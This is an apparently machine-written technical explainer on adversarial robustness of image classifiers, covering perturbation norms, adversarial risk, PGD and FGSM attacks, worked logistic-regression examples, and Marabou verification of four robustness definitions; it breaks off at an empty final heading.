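# Adversarial robustness as bounded change in a classifier's output, and what a change in loss says about it

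## What a classifier outputs, what counts as a small perturbation, and how loss is measured

A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs such as photographs, e-mails or files into classes. It is adversarially robust if a small change to the input, deliberately chosen to alter its output, can alter that output only slightly or not at all. Many classifiers are not robust. An image classifier that is highly accurate on ordinary photographs may misclassify an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Spam filters and malware detectors have a similar weakness, and people who send spam or malware have a motive to exploit it.

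### From logits to a predicted class

A classifier with K classes is a function. It takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness values of an image, and returns K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, one for each class. Practitioners call these scores logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, which is also the one with the largest probability.

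Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes, and returns the logits 2, 1 and −1 for a photograph of a cat. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 10.475. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the classifier predicts "cat". The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. A positive margin means the prediction is correct.

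This output can be scored with two losses. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, here −ln 0.705 = 0.349. If a small change to the photograph moves the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and −1, the probabilities become 0.406, 0.549 and 0.045, and the prediction becomes "dog". The margin falls to −0.3, the 0-1 loss rises from 0 to 1, and the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.349 to 0.900.

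Cross-entropy changes smoothly with the logits, so it has a useful gradient, whereas the 0-1 loss is flat except where it jumps. However, a cross-entropy value does not always determine whether the prediction is correct. If the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct. With three classes, if the loss is above ln 3 ≈ 1.099, the true class has less than a third of the probability, so the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. For example, if the true class has probability 0.45, the loss is 0.799, and the prediction is right if the other two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.15 but wrong if they are 0.50 and 0.05.

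### Perturbations and the ε-ball

A perturbation is a vector r that an adversary adds to the input x, so that the classifier receives x + r. Its size depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. For r = (0.03, −0.01, 0.02), the ℓ2 norm is about 0.037 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.03. The ε-ball around x contains every point x + r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε, and these are the inputs the adversary is allowed to produce.

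The most common radius in the image literature is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides by 255 to scale the values to between 0 and 1. A radius of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the adversary move every colour value up or down by as much as 8 steps, independently of the others. Papers that keep the original scale write the same radius as ε = 8.

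The choice of norm matters as much as the radius. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. The leaderboard of *RobustBench* (2020), which ranks classifiers by robustness, also has a CIFAR-10 category with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Within that radius, an adversary can move every value by about 2.3 steps of 1/255, or move a single value by 127 steps and leave the rest unchanged. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore each include perturbations that the other excludes. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the leaderboard holds 98 models in the ℓ∞ category and 20 in the ℓ2 category, and that it uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

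These radii are conventions, and researchers dispute them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the images that a standard attack produces at that radius. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, acknowledge that few real attackers control every pixel and that none has to stay inside a ball, but they defend robustness within the ball as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. The radius does have a clear upper limit, because an adversary who may move each value by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image into uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the class.

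### Adversarial examples and adversarial risk

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong, made by slightly perturbing one that it gets right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest r, in the ℓ2 norm, that made a network assign a chosen wrong class to x + r while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Their results show that the direction of a perturbation can matter far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

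Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently found the same phenomenon in computer security, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files by lowering the detector's score as far as possible within a fixed distance of the original file. Merely crossing the decision threshold would have been a weaker attack, because the defender could undo it by shifting the threshold slightly. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) that work on evading spam filters is older still.

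One adversarial example shows a failure at one input. To describe a classifier as a whole, researchers use adversarial risk, the expected worst-case 0-1 loss:

R_adv(f) = E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + r) ≠ y} ]

Here f(x) is the predicted class, y is the true label of x, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A single misclassified point in the ball makes the maximum 1 for that input. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the adversarial risk. If a classifier gets nine of ten test images right, and three of those nine have a misclassified point in their ball, the ordinary error is 10%, the adversarial risk is 40% and the robust accuracy is 60%.

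Nobody can minimise this quantity by gradient methods, because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a smooth surrogate loss L in its place, with cross-entropy as their example, and trained the network's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

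The inner maximum is the highest loss the adversary can reach at one input. Subtracting the loss at the unperturbed input gives the loss gap. Mądry and colleagues reason that a small worst-case loss rules out adversarial examples, because the loss is then small for every allowed perturbation. For cross-entropy, this is exact at any input whose worst-case loss is below ln 2. An average worst-case loss below ln 2 guarantees less, because a few inputs can have very high loss while most have almost none. Inferring a wrong class from a high loss is even less reliable, and attacks that maximise cross-entropy sometimes fail for that reason.

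### How an attack searches the ball

The standard way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss. The attacker then moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss, projects the result back into the ball if necessary, and repeats. For an ℓ∞ ball, projection means clipping each value to its allowed interval. With ε = 8 and a step of 2, a colour value that was originally 100 might start at 105, move to 107 and then to 109, and be clipped to 108. The search is not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together,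 without outliers. This is good evidence that gradient searches reach similar losses, but there could still be an isolated, higher peak that none of them finds.

For this reason, a robust accuracy that rests on attacks is an upper bound on the true one. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues illustrates the point at ε = 8:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
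| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same network, and only the attacker's effort differs. To make results comparable, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. AutoAttack can still slightly overestimate robust accuracy. A top entry from March 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest attack then known. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no point in the ball changes the prediction, so the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

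### Three readings of an unchanged prediction

The definition of adversarial risk above compares f(x + r) with y, the label of the original input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature and shows that this is one of three possible comparisons. The other two compare f(x + r) with the model's own prediction at x, or with the true label of x + r. Gourdeau and colleagues and Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023, *Reliable learning in challenging environments*), among others, use the same ideas under other names.

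| The class at x + r must equal | Names in the literature | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| the true label of x | corrupted-instance risk (Diochnos and colleagues); constant in the ball (Gourdeau and colleagues); stability loss (Balcan and colleagues) | the label of x |
| the model's own prediction at x | prediction-change risk (Diochnos and colleagues); ε-local robustness (Mangal and colleagues) | the model alone |
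| the true label of x + r | error-region risk (Diochnos and colleagues); exact in the ball (Gourdeau and colleagues); true-label loss (Balcan and colleagues) | true labels throughout the ball |

All three readings agree when the classifier is right about x and no allowed perturbation changes the true label. Most work on images assumes the second condition, on the grounds that people cannot see the perturbation. Comparison with the original label is also the most practical of the readings that involve correctness, since it needs only a labelled test set.

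When either condition fails, the answers can differ greatly. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input is useless, but it is perfectly robust if we compare its predictions only with each other, because they never change. A perfect classifier, on the other hand, can count as not robust at all. Gourdeau and colleagues consider parity, the function that tells whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Flipping any one bit changes the correct answer. For example, 101 has an even number of ones, and flipping its middle bit gives 111, which has an odd number. A classifier that computes parity without error therefore changes its answer whenever a bit is flipped. Its adversarial risk is 1 if every change in its answer counts as an error, but 0 if only wrong answers do.

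Diochnos and colleagues give an example where the size of the disagreement can be calculated. The true rule returns "yes" when 2 particular bits are both 1, the learned rule returns "yes" when 20 particular bits are all 1, and inputs are drawn uniformly at random. By their formula, an adversary needs about 10 flips on average to change the learned rule's prediction, because about half of its 20 bits are 0 and all of them must become 1. To make the prediction wrong, the adversary needs at most 3 flips on average. Setting the 2 bits of the true rule to 1 is usually enough, because the right answer is then "yes" while the learned rule still returns "no". Measuring only changes of prediction would therefore greatly overstate this classifier's robustness.

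The problem also arises with real data. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test digits, the classifier provably returned the original label everywhere in the ball. The researchers then altered digits by hand within that radius, and in 88% of cases human labellers no longer saw the original digit. The classifier agreed with the labellers on only 12% of these images. If every human reader now sees a 3 as a 5, a classifier that still returns "3" counts as robust under the original label even though its answer is now wrong.

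That radius is 0.4 of the full brightness range, about thirteen times the 8/255 usually used for photographs, so the result does not show that 8/255 has the same defect. It does show that a certificate is meaningful only if the label stays fixed inside the ball. From here on, classification robustness means that no perturbation of size at most ε makes the predicted class differ from the original label. Standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness instead limit how much the numerical output may change.

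### Notation

Here, r is the perturbation, ε is its largest allowed size in a stated norm, and δ is the largest allowed change in the output. Szegedy and colleagues also wrote x + r and ε, but much of the later literature uses the letters differently. Mądry and colleagues, Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification (2020)* all write δ for the perturbation, so their x + δ is x + r here. Tramèr and colleagues write Δ for it. Diochnos and colleagues use r for the radius, which is ε here. Gourdeau and colleagues call the radius ρ and keep ε and δ for the accuracy and confidence of a learning algorithm. Within one chapter, Zhao uses δ both for the perturbation and for a parameter of differential privacy. In probabilistic guarantees of this kind, δ is a probability and does not limit how far an output may move.

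## A linear classifier, where every quantity can be computed exactly

For a linear classifier with two classes, a short calculation gives the exact highest loss in the ε-ball, whereas an attack on a deep network only estimates it.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the products to get the score s = w·x. Many versions also add a constant, which is zero here. The classifier predicts the positive class when s is above zero and the negative class when s is below zero. The score is the positive logit minus the negative one, so for a positive example it equals the margin. The softmax then simplifies to p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and the cross-entropy loss of a positive example is ln(1 + exp(−s)). Statisticians call this model logistic regression.

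The loss falls whenever the score rises, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. With only two classes, the loss also determines whether the prediction is correct, because it is below ln 2 for every correct prediction and above ln 2 for every wrong one.

### The worst perturbation

Adding r to the input changes the score from w·x to w·x + w·r, so the adversary wants w·r to be as negative as possible. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each entry of r can be anything from −ε to ε, independently of the others. The term wᵢrᵢ is lowest when rᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to wᵢ, and it then equals −ε|wᵢ|. The worst perturbation of a positive example is therefore

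r = −ε·sign(w), which lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum of the absolute values of w's entries is its ℓ1 norm, ‖w‖₁. For a negative example, the adversary wants to raise the score, so r has the opposite sign.

More generally, if the adversary must keep ‖r‖_p ≤ ε, the largest possible change in the score is ε‖w‖_q, where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm (1/p + 1/q = 1). This follows from Hölder's inequality, |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q‖r‖_p, because some r with ‖r‖_p = ε makes the two sides equal. Zhao points out that the same rule gives the exact distance from x to the decision boundary, |s|/‖w‖_q.

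### One example from start to finish

Let w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 0.5), a positive example. The score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, the probability of the positive class is 0.818, and the loss is 0.201. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, an ℓ∞ adversary can lower the score by at most 3ε. At ε = 0.2, the worst perturbation is (−0.2, 0.2), which moves the input to (0.8, 0.7) and lowers the score to 0.9. The last column of the table is an approximation explained below.

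| ε | Lowest score | Probability | δ, the fall in probability | Highest loss | Loss gap | First-order estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0 | 0.201 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.794 | 0.023 | 0.231 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.107 | 0.341 | 0.140 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.318 | 0.693 | 0.492 | 0.274 |

At ε = 0.5, the adversary can lower the score to zero, which raises the loss to ln 2. At any larger radius, it can flip the class. At ε = 0.2, the classifier has classification robustness at this input because the lowest score is still positive. It also has standard robustness if δ, the limit on the change in probability, is 0.11, but not if δ is 0.10.

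The choice of norm changes these results. The table below keeps the same input and classifier, with ε = 0.2 in each norm.

| Limit on r | Dual norm of w | Worst r | Lowest score | Radius at which the class flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3 | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 2.236 | (−0.179, 0.089) | 1.053 | 0.671 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 2 | (−0.2, 0) | 1.1 | 0.75 |

An ℓ1 adversary has a single budget for all entries, and spends it on the input with the largest weight.

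### Estimating the loss gap from the gradient

For most classifiers the exact gap is out of reach, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is cheap to compute. Near x, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of that gradient with r. The dual-norm rule then applies to the gradient just as it did to w:

loss gap ≈ ε‖∇ₓL‖_q

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that for any differentiable loss, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε raises the loss by at most about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, to first order. In the example, the gradient is −(1 − p)w = (−0.365, 0.182), and its ℓ1 norm is 0.547. With ε = 0.2, the estimate is 0.109, while the true gap between adversarial and clean loss is 0.140.

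The estimate is too low because the loss is a convex function of the score. As the score falls, the loss rises faster, at a rate of 0.182 per unit of score at s = 1.5 and 0.289 at s = 0.9. The estimate uses the first rate for the whole change. Adding a second-order term, ½p(1 − p)(ε‖w‖₁)², which equals 0.027, brings the estimate to 0.136. For logistic regression, the first-order estimate can never exceed the true gap, because a tangent to a convex curve lies on or below it. The loss of a deep network need not be convex in the input, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

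The same formula describes the effect of training against such perturbations. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, prove that training on one-step adversarial examples is equivalent, up to terms of order ε², to adding ε times the gradient's dual norm to the loss. They also give an upper bound on the gap, using the steepest slope of the loss anywhere rather than the slope at x. In the example, that bound is 0.6, more than four times the true gap.

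A loss gap also depends on how confident the classifier is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every decision unchanged but alters the cross-entropy. The effect can be large, and it does not always go in the same direction:

| w | Score at x | Lowest score, ε = 0.2 | δ | Loss gap | Radius at which the class flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.5 |
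| (2, −1) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.107 | 0.140 | 0.5 |
| (20, −10) | 15 | 9 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

These three classifiers make identical predictions on every input, perturbed or not, yet their loss gaps differ by a factor of more than a thousand. So a small gap is not evidence that the boundary is far away. The highest loss is more informative, because comparing it with ln 2 shows whether the adversary can flip the class.

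### Why many small changes add up

In the two-input example the adversary had to move both inputs by 0.5, but with more inputs, much smaller changes are enough. MNIST digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and ε = 0.1. The worst perturbation moves the score by 784 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.57, so a digit with a score of 1.5 ends up at −0.07, on the wrong side of the boundary.

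Random noise within the same limit has almost no effect on the score. If each pixel moves by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the contributions to the score mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3, or about 0.03, so the probability of the right class typically stays between 0.81 and 0.82. This noise has less effect than the worst perturbation partly because most of its changes are smaller than 0.1. But noise that moves every pixel by exactly 0.1, up or down at random, has the same Euclidean length as the worst perturbation and still typically shifts the score by only 0.056. The worst perturbation shifts the score 28 times as much (28 is the square root of 784) solely because of its direction.

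Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this calculation to explain adversarial examples in general. If n weights have average size m, the worst perturbation moves the score by εmn. This grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. They also compared training on random noise with training on adversarial examples. A network trained on digits with random noise of ±ε on each pixel misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial digits, and one trained with uniform noise misclassified 90.4%. A network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

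Larger inputs may not make a classifier more vulnerable, although the formula suggests they do. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the unperturbed score w·x also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio of the perturbation's effect to that score need not change. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, using ordinary MNIST digits and digits enlarged to 200 × 200 pixels. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.164 in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones, so the extra pixels made almost no difference.

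Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side, and found that vulnerability rose with the square root of the number of inputs. This is slower than the direct proportion that εmn implies with m fixed, because networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights. Training on PGD examples weakened the dependence on image size, and large enough perturbations during training eliminated it.

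The two findings are compatible if the effect of adding inputs depends on how fast the weights shrink. If the weights shrink like 1/n, ‖w‖₁ stays constant and enlarging the image doesn't reduce robustness. If they shrink only like 1/√n, as the usual random starting weights do, ‖w‖₁ grows like √n. The weights in Tanay and Griffin's classifiers probably shrank like 1/n, since the enlarged digits contained little new information.

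### The fast gradient sign method

Earlier explanations of adversarial examples had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and so a perturbation that defeats a linear model should damage a deep network as well. The attack they derived, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats the loss as linear around x and takes the worst ℓ∞ step:

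r = ε·sign(∇ₓL)

FGSM needs one gradient computation. For logistic regression it finds the exact worst-case perturbation, even though the loss is curved, because the gradient changes in length but never in direction. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a logistic regression model for 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of its FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 usually used for photographs, but a perturbation of only 0.007 also changed the prediction of a large ImageNet network.

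The linear view also suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should share its weaknesses. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an example made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the linear view did not explain all the shared mistakes.

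### What linearity leaves unexplained in deep networks

The linear picture is most accurate for untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. They prove that one gradient step flips the predicted class with probability at least 0.95. For a typical input, the step's ℓ2 length is about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension. The proof works because the gradient hardly changes over such a short distance, so the output falls almost linearly.

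Trained networks also follow the first-order estimate when ε is small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks with several methods and found that the average size of the loss gradient almost determined how vulnerable each network was. Their attacks changed pixels by at most 0.5% of the brightness range, about a sixth of 8/255.

At 8/255 the approximation is much less reliable. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, lost about ten more points of accuracy to 20 small PGD steps than to one large step. If the gradient kept its direction throughout the ball, the extra steps would not strengthen the attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, count this advantage of iterative attacks as evidence against the linear explanation.

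Training can destroy the linearity that FGSM relies on. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured the cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the ball, which is 1 for a linear model. They trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. At first FGSM worked well, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Then, within a single pass through the training data, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. Anyone who tested this network only with FGSM would have wrongly concluded that it had become far more robust.

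Tanay and Griffin also argue that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They built two classes of 100 × 100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. If each of the 5,000 pixels on the right has weight 1 and the threshold is halfway between the two classes' scores, a white image has a margin of 2,500 and ‖w‖₁ is 5,000. The class flips at ε = 0.5, when the right half is mid-grey and a person could not name the class either. A perturbation of 0.1 per pixel moves the score by 500, a fifth of the margin. Vulnerability therefore depends on the ratio of the margin to the dual norm of the weights, which can be high or low in a linear model.

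They add that the perturbations that fool a linear model on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary is close. They found that the boundary stays close throughout subspaces of up to 50 dimensions, which fits Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets. They also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter as well as more distant. This complicates the linear account, because if excessive linearity were the main cause of adversarial examples, one would expect more robust networks to have more curved boundaries.

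Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Salvatore and colleagues instead attribute the vulnerability to the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of the class, so almost any image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, they found higher robust accuracy when this set had fewer dimensions. That correlation fits their account, but it could also arise if adversarial training separately improves robustness and lowers the dimension.

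## Four definitions of robustness tested with a verifier

A formula determines whether a linear classifier is robust, but there is no such formula for a deep network, and failing to find an attack doesn't prove that the network is robust. To prove robustness, researchers use a verifier, a program that takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier proves that the condition holds for every allowed input, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

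Anyone using a verifier has to choose which robustness condition to check. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues identified four conditions that researchers call robustness, worked out which ones imply which, and checked three of them with the verifier Marabou.

### The definitions and where they come from

Let g(x) be the list of outputs (logits or probabilities) for input x, and let g_y(x) be the output for the true class y. Each condition below must hold for every perturbation r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

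| Definition | Condition | Training method behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the largest entry of g(x + r) is that of class y | data augmentation |
| Standard robustness | ‖g(x + r) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ | adversarial training |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖g(x + r) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ | Lipschitz training |
| Strong classification robustness | g_y(x + r) > τ, where g_y is a probability | training with logical constraints |

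Data augmentation aims to keep the class the same by adding altered copies of the training images under their original labels. Lipschitz training limits how steeply the output can change, for example by restricting the weight matrices.

Adversarial training is less closely linked to standard robustness than it appears in the table. Adversarial training compares the output at x + r with the true label, whereas standard robustness compares it with the output at x. A network that gives the same wrong output with high confidence throughout the ball has perfect standard robustness and a very high adversarial loss.

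Strong classification robustness comes from DL2, a method that turns logical formulas into loss functions. DL2 cannot do this for classification robustness, because picking the largest entry is not differentiable. The definition used with DL2 instead requires the probability of the true class to stay above τ = 0.52, which also keeps the cross-entropy loss below −ln 0.52, or about 0.654.

### Which definitions imply which

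Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL. The proof is one line:

‖g(x + r) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ ≤ εL

With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, for instance, the output can move by at most 1.

The converse fails, because standard robustness does not limit how abruptly the output changes inside the ball. Suppose a single output rises by 100 times the distance the input moves until it has risen by 1, and then stays flat. At ε = 0.1, the classifier has standard robustness with δ = 1. But an input step of 0.005 changes the output by 0.5, and a Lipschitz bound with L = 10 would allow only 0.05.

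Casadio and colleagues also say that some models with standard robustness have no Lipschitz bound. This is true of functions with jumps, but not of the networks they tested, which use ReLU units. These units pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it has a steepest slope and therefore a finite L. That L may still be far larger than δ/ε, as in the example, where L is 100 and δ/ε is 10.

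Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when τ is at least 0.5, because the true class then has more than half of the probability. The implication does not hold below 0.5. With τ = 0.4, for example, a true class at 0.42 satisfies the strong condition even if another class has 0.50. The converse is also false. A network that gives the true class 0.45 and two other classes 0.30 and 0.25 throughout the ball satisfies classification robustness, but it fails strong classification robustness with τ = 0.52.

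Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an ambiguous digit that a network gives a 51% probability of being a 7. Let δ be 0.10.

- A perturbation lowers the probability to 49%, and the prediction changes to 9. The output has moved by only 0.02, so standard robustness survives and classification robustness does not.
- A perturbation raises the probability to 91%. The class is unchanged, but the output has moved by 0.40, so classification robustness survives and standard robustness does not.

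On clear images, the two definitions usually agree. If the network's confidence starts at 85%, a fall to 83% breaks neither condition, and a fall to 45% that changes the prediction breaks both.

Casadio and colleagues think classification robustness gives the wrong verdict on the ambiguous digit in both cases, and they advise against using it where possible. Whether they are right depends on how people use the output. A jump from 51% to 91% is a serious fault if someone reads the probability, but only the change from 7 to 9 matters if a machine acts on the predicted class alone. Casadio and colleagues also accept that most datasets give each image a single label, and that training images then usually lie away from any boundary between classes.

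### What Marabou proved

*Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing such properties, uses nine queries to check that one handwritten digit keeps its class, one for each wrong digit. Each query looks for an allowed perturbation that gives the wrong digit at least as high a score as the right one. If no such perturbation exists, the digit has classification robustness.

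Casadio and colleagues used two image collections, Fashion-MNIST and a reduced version of GTSRB. Fashion-MNIST contains 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The reduced GTSRB contains 48 × 48 greyscale pictures of German traffic signs, also in ten classes. The networks had one hidden layer, with 100 ReLU units for the tests with attacks and 30 for the tests with Marabou, to make verification easier.

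For each dataset, the researchers trained a baseline network on cross-entropy alone and three others with an added penalty for violating one of the definitions. They used PGD to generate the perturbations for the penalty. Marabou cannot process a softmax, so the networks output raw scores limited to between −100 and 100. The researchers checked 200 test images per network in the ℓ∞ norm, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table shows the percentage of images for which each property held.

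| Images | Property checked | Baseline | Trained for strong classification robustness | Trained for standard robustness | Trained for Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | Classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
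| Traffic signs | Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Traffic signs | Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Poor accuracy does not explain the low figures, since the 100-unit versions of these networks correctly classified 87% to 88% of the clothing images and 92% to 93% of the sign images.

The Fashion-MNIST network trained for standard robustness met that definition on 65.8% of images, but kept the right class on only 2.0%. (65.8% of 200 images is not a whole number, so Marabou probably did not settle every case.) A limit of δ = 10 on raw scores still allows the class to change. If the true class scores 12 and another class scores 4, a perturbation can move them to 3 and 9 without moving either by more than 10. The limit rules out a change of class only if the true class starts more than 20 points ahead.

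A network can also gain standard robustness without getting better at keeping the right class. Scaling down all its scores, like scaling down a linear classifier's weights, makes every change in the scores smaller but leaves the predictions the same. One cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.5% to 65.8% came from this scaling without knowing the sizes of the scores.

Lipschitz training did much better, with 100% for standard robustness and 34% for classification robustness on Fashion-MNIST. The first result makes sense, since training for a stronger property should help with a weaker one. Casadio and colleagues point out that the second does not follow from their theory. It also did not hold for the traffic signs, where the same training gave 97% for standard robustness and 4.5% for classification robustness. The smallest differences in the table mean little, because 1.5% and 2.0% differ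 by only one image out of 200.

Training for strong classification robustness barely improved classification robustness, although the former is the stronger property. The missing softmax may be one reason. If the threshold of 0.52 applied to raw scores, a true class with a score of 0.6 would meet it even when another class scored 5.

The zeros for Lipschitz robustness partly result from the chosen numbers. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, this property implies δ = 1, so at the edge of the ball it was ten times as strict as the standard robustness that Marabou checked. L = 100 would have made the two equally strict there. For the clothing images, L = 10 also requires the gradient of each score to have an ℓ1 norm of at most 10 near x, or an average of about 0.013 per pixel. Casadio and colleagues add that verifiers such as Marabou cannot yet handle properties this strong, so some of the zeros may reflect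 queries that Marabou could not settle.

### Attacks and random samples give higher scores

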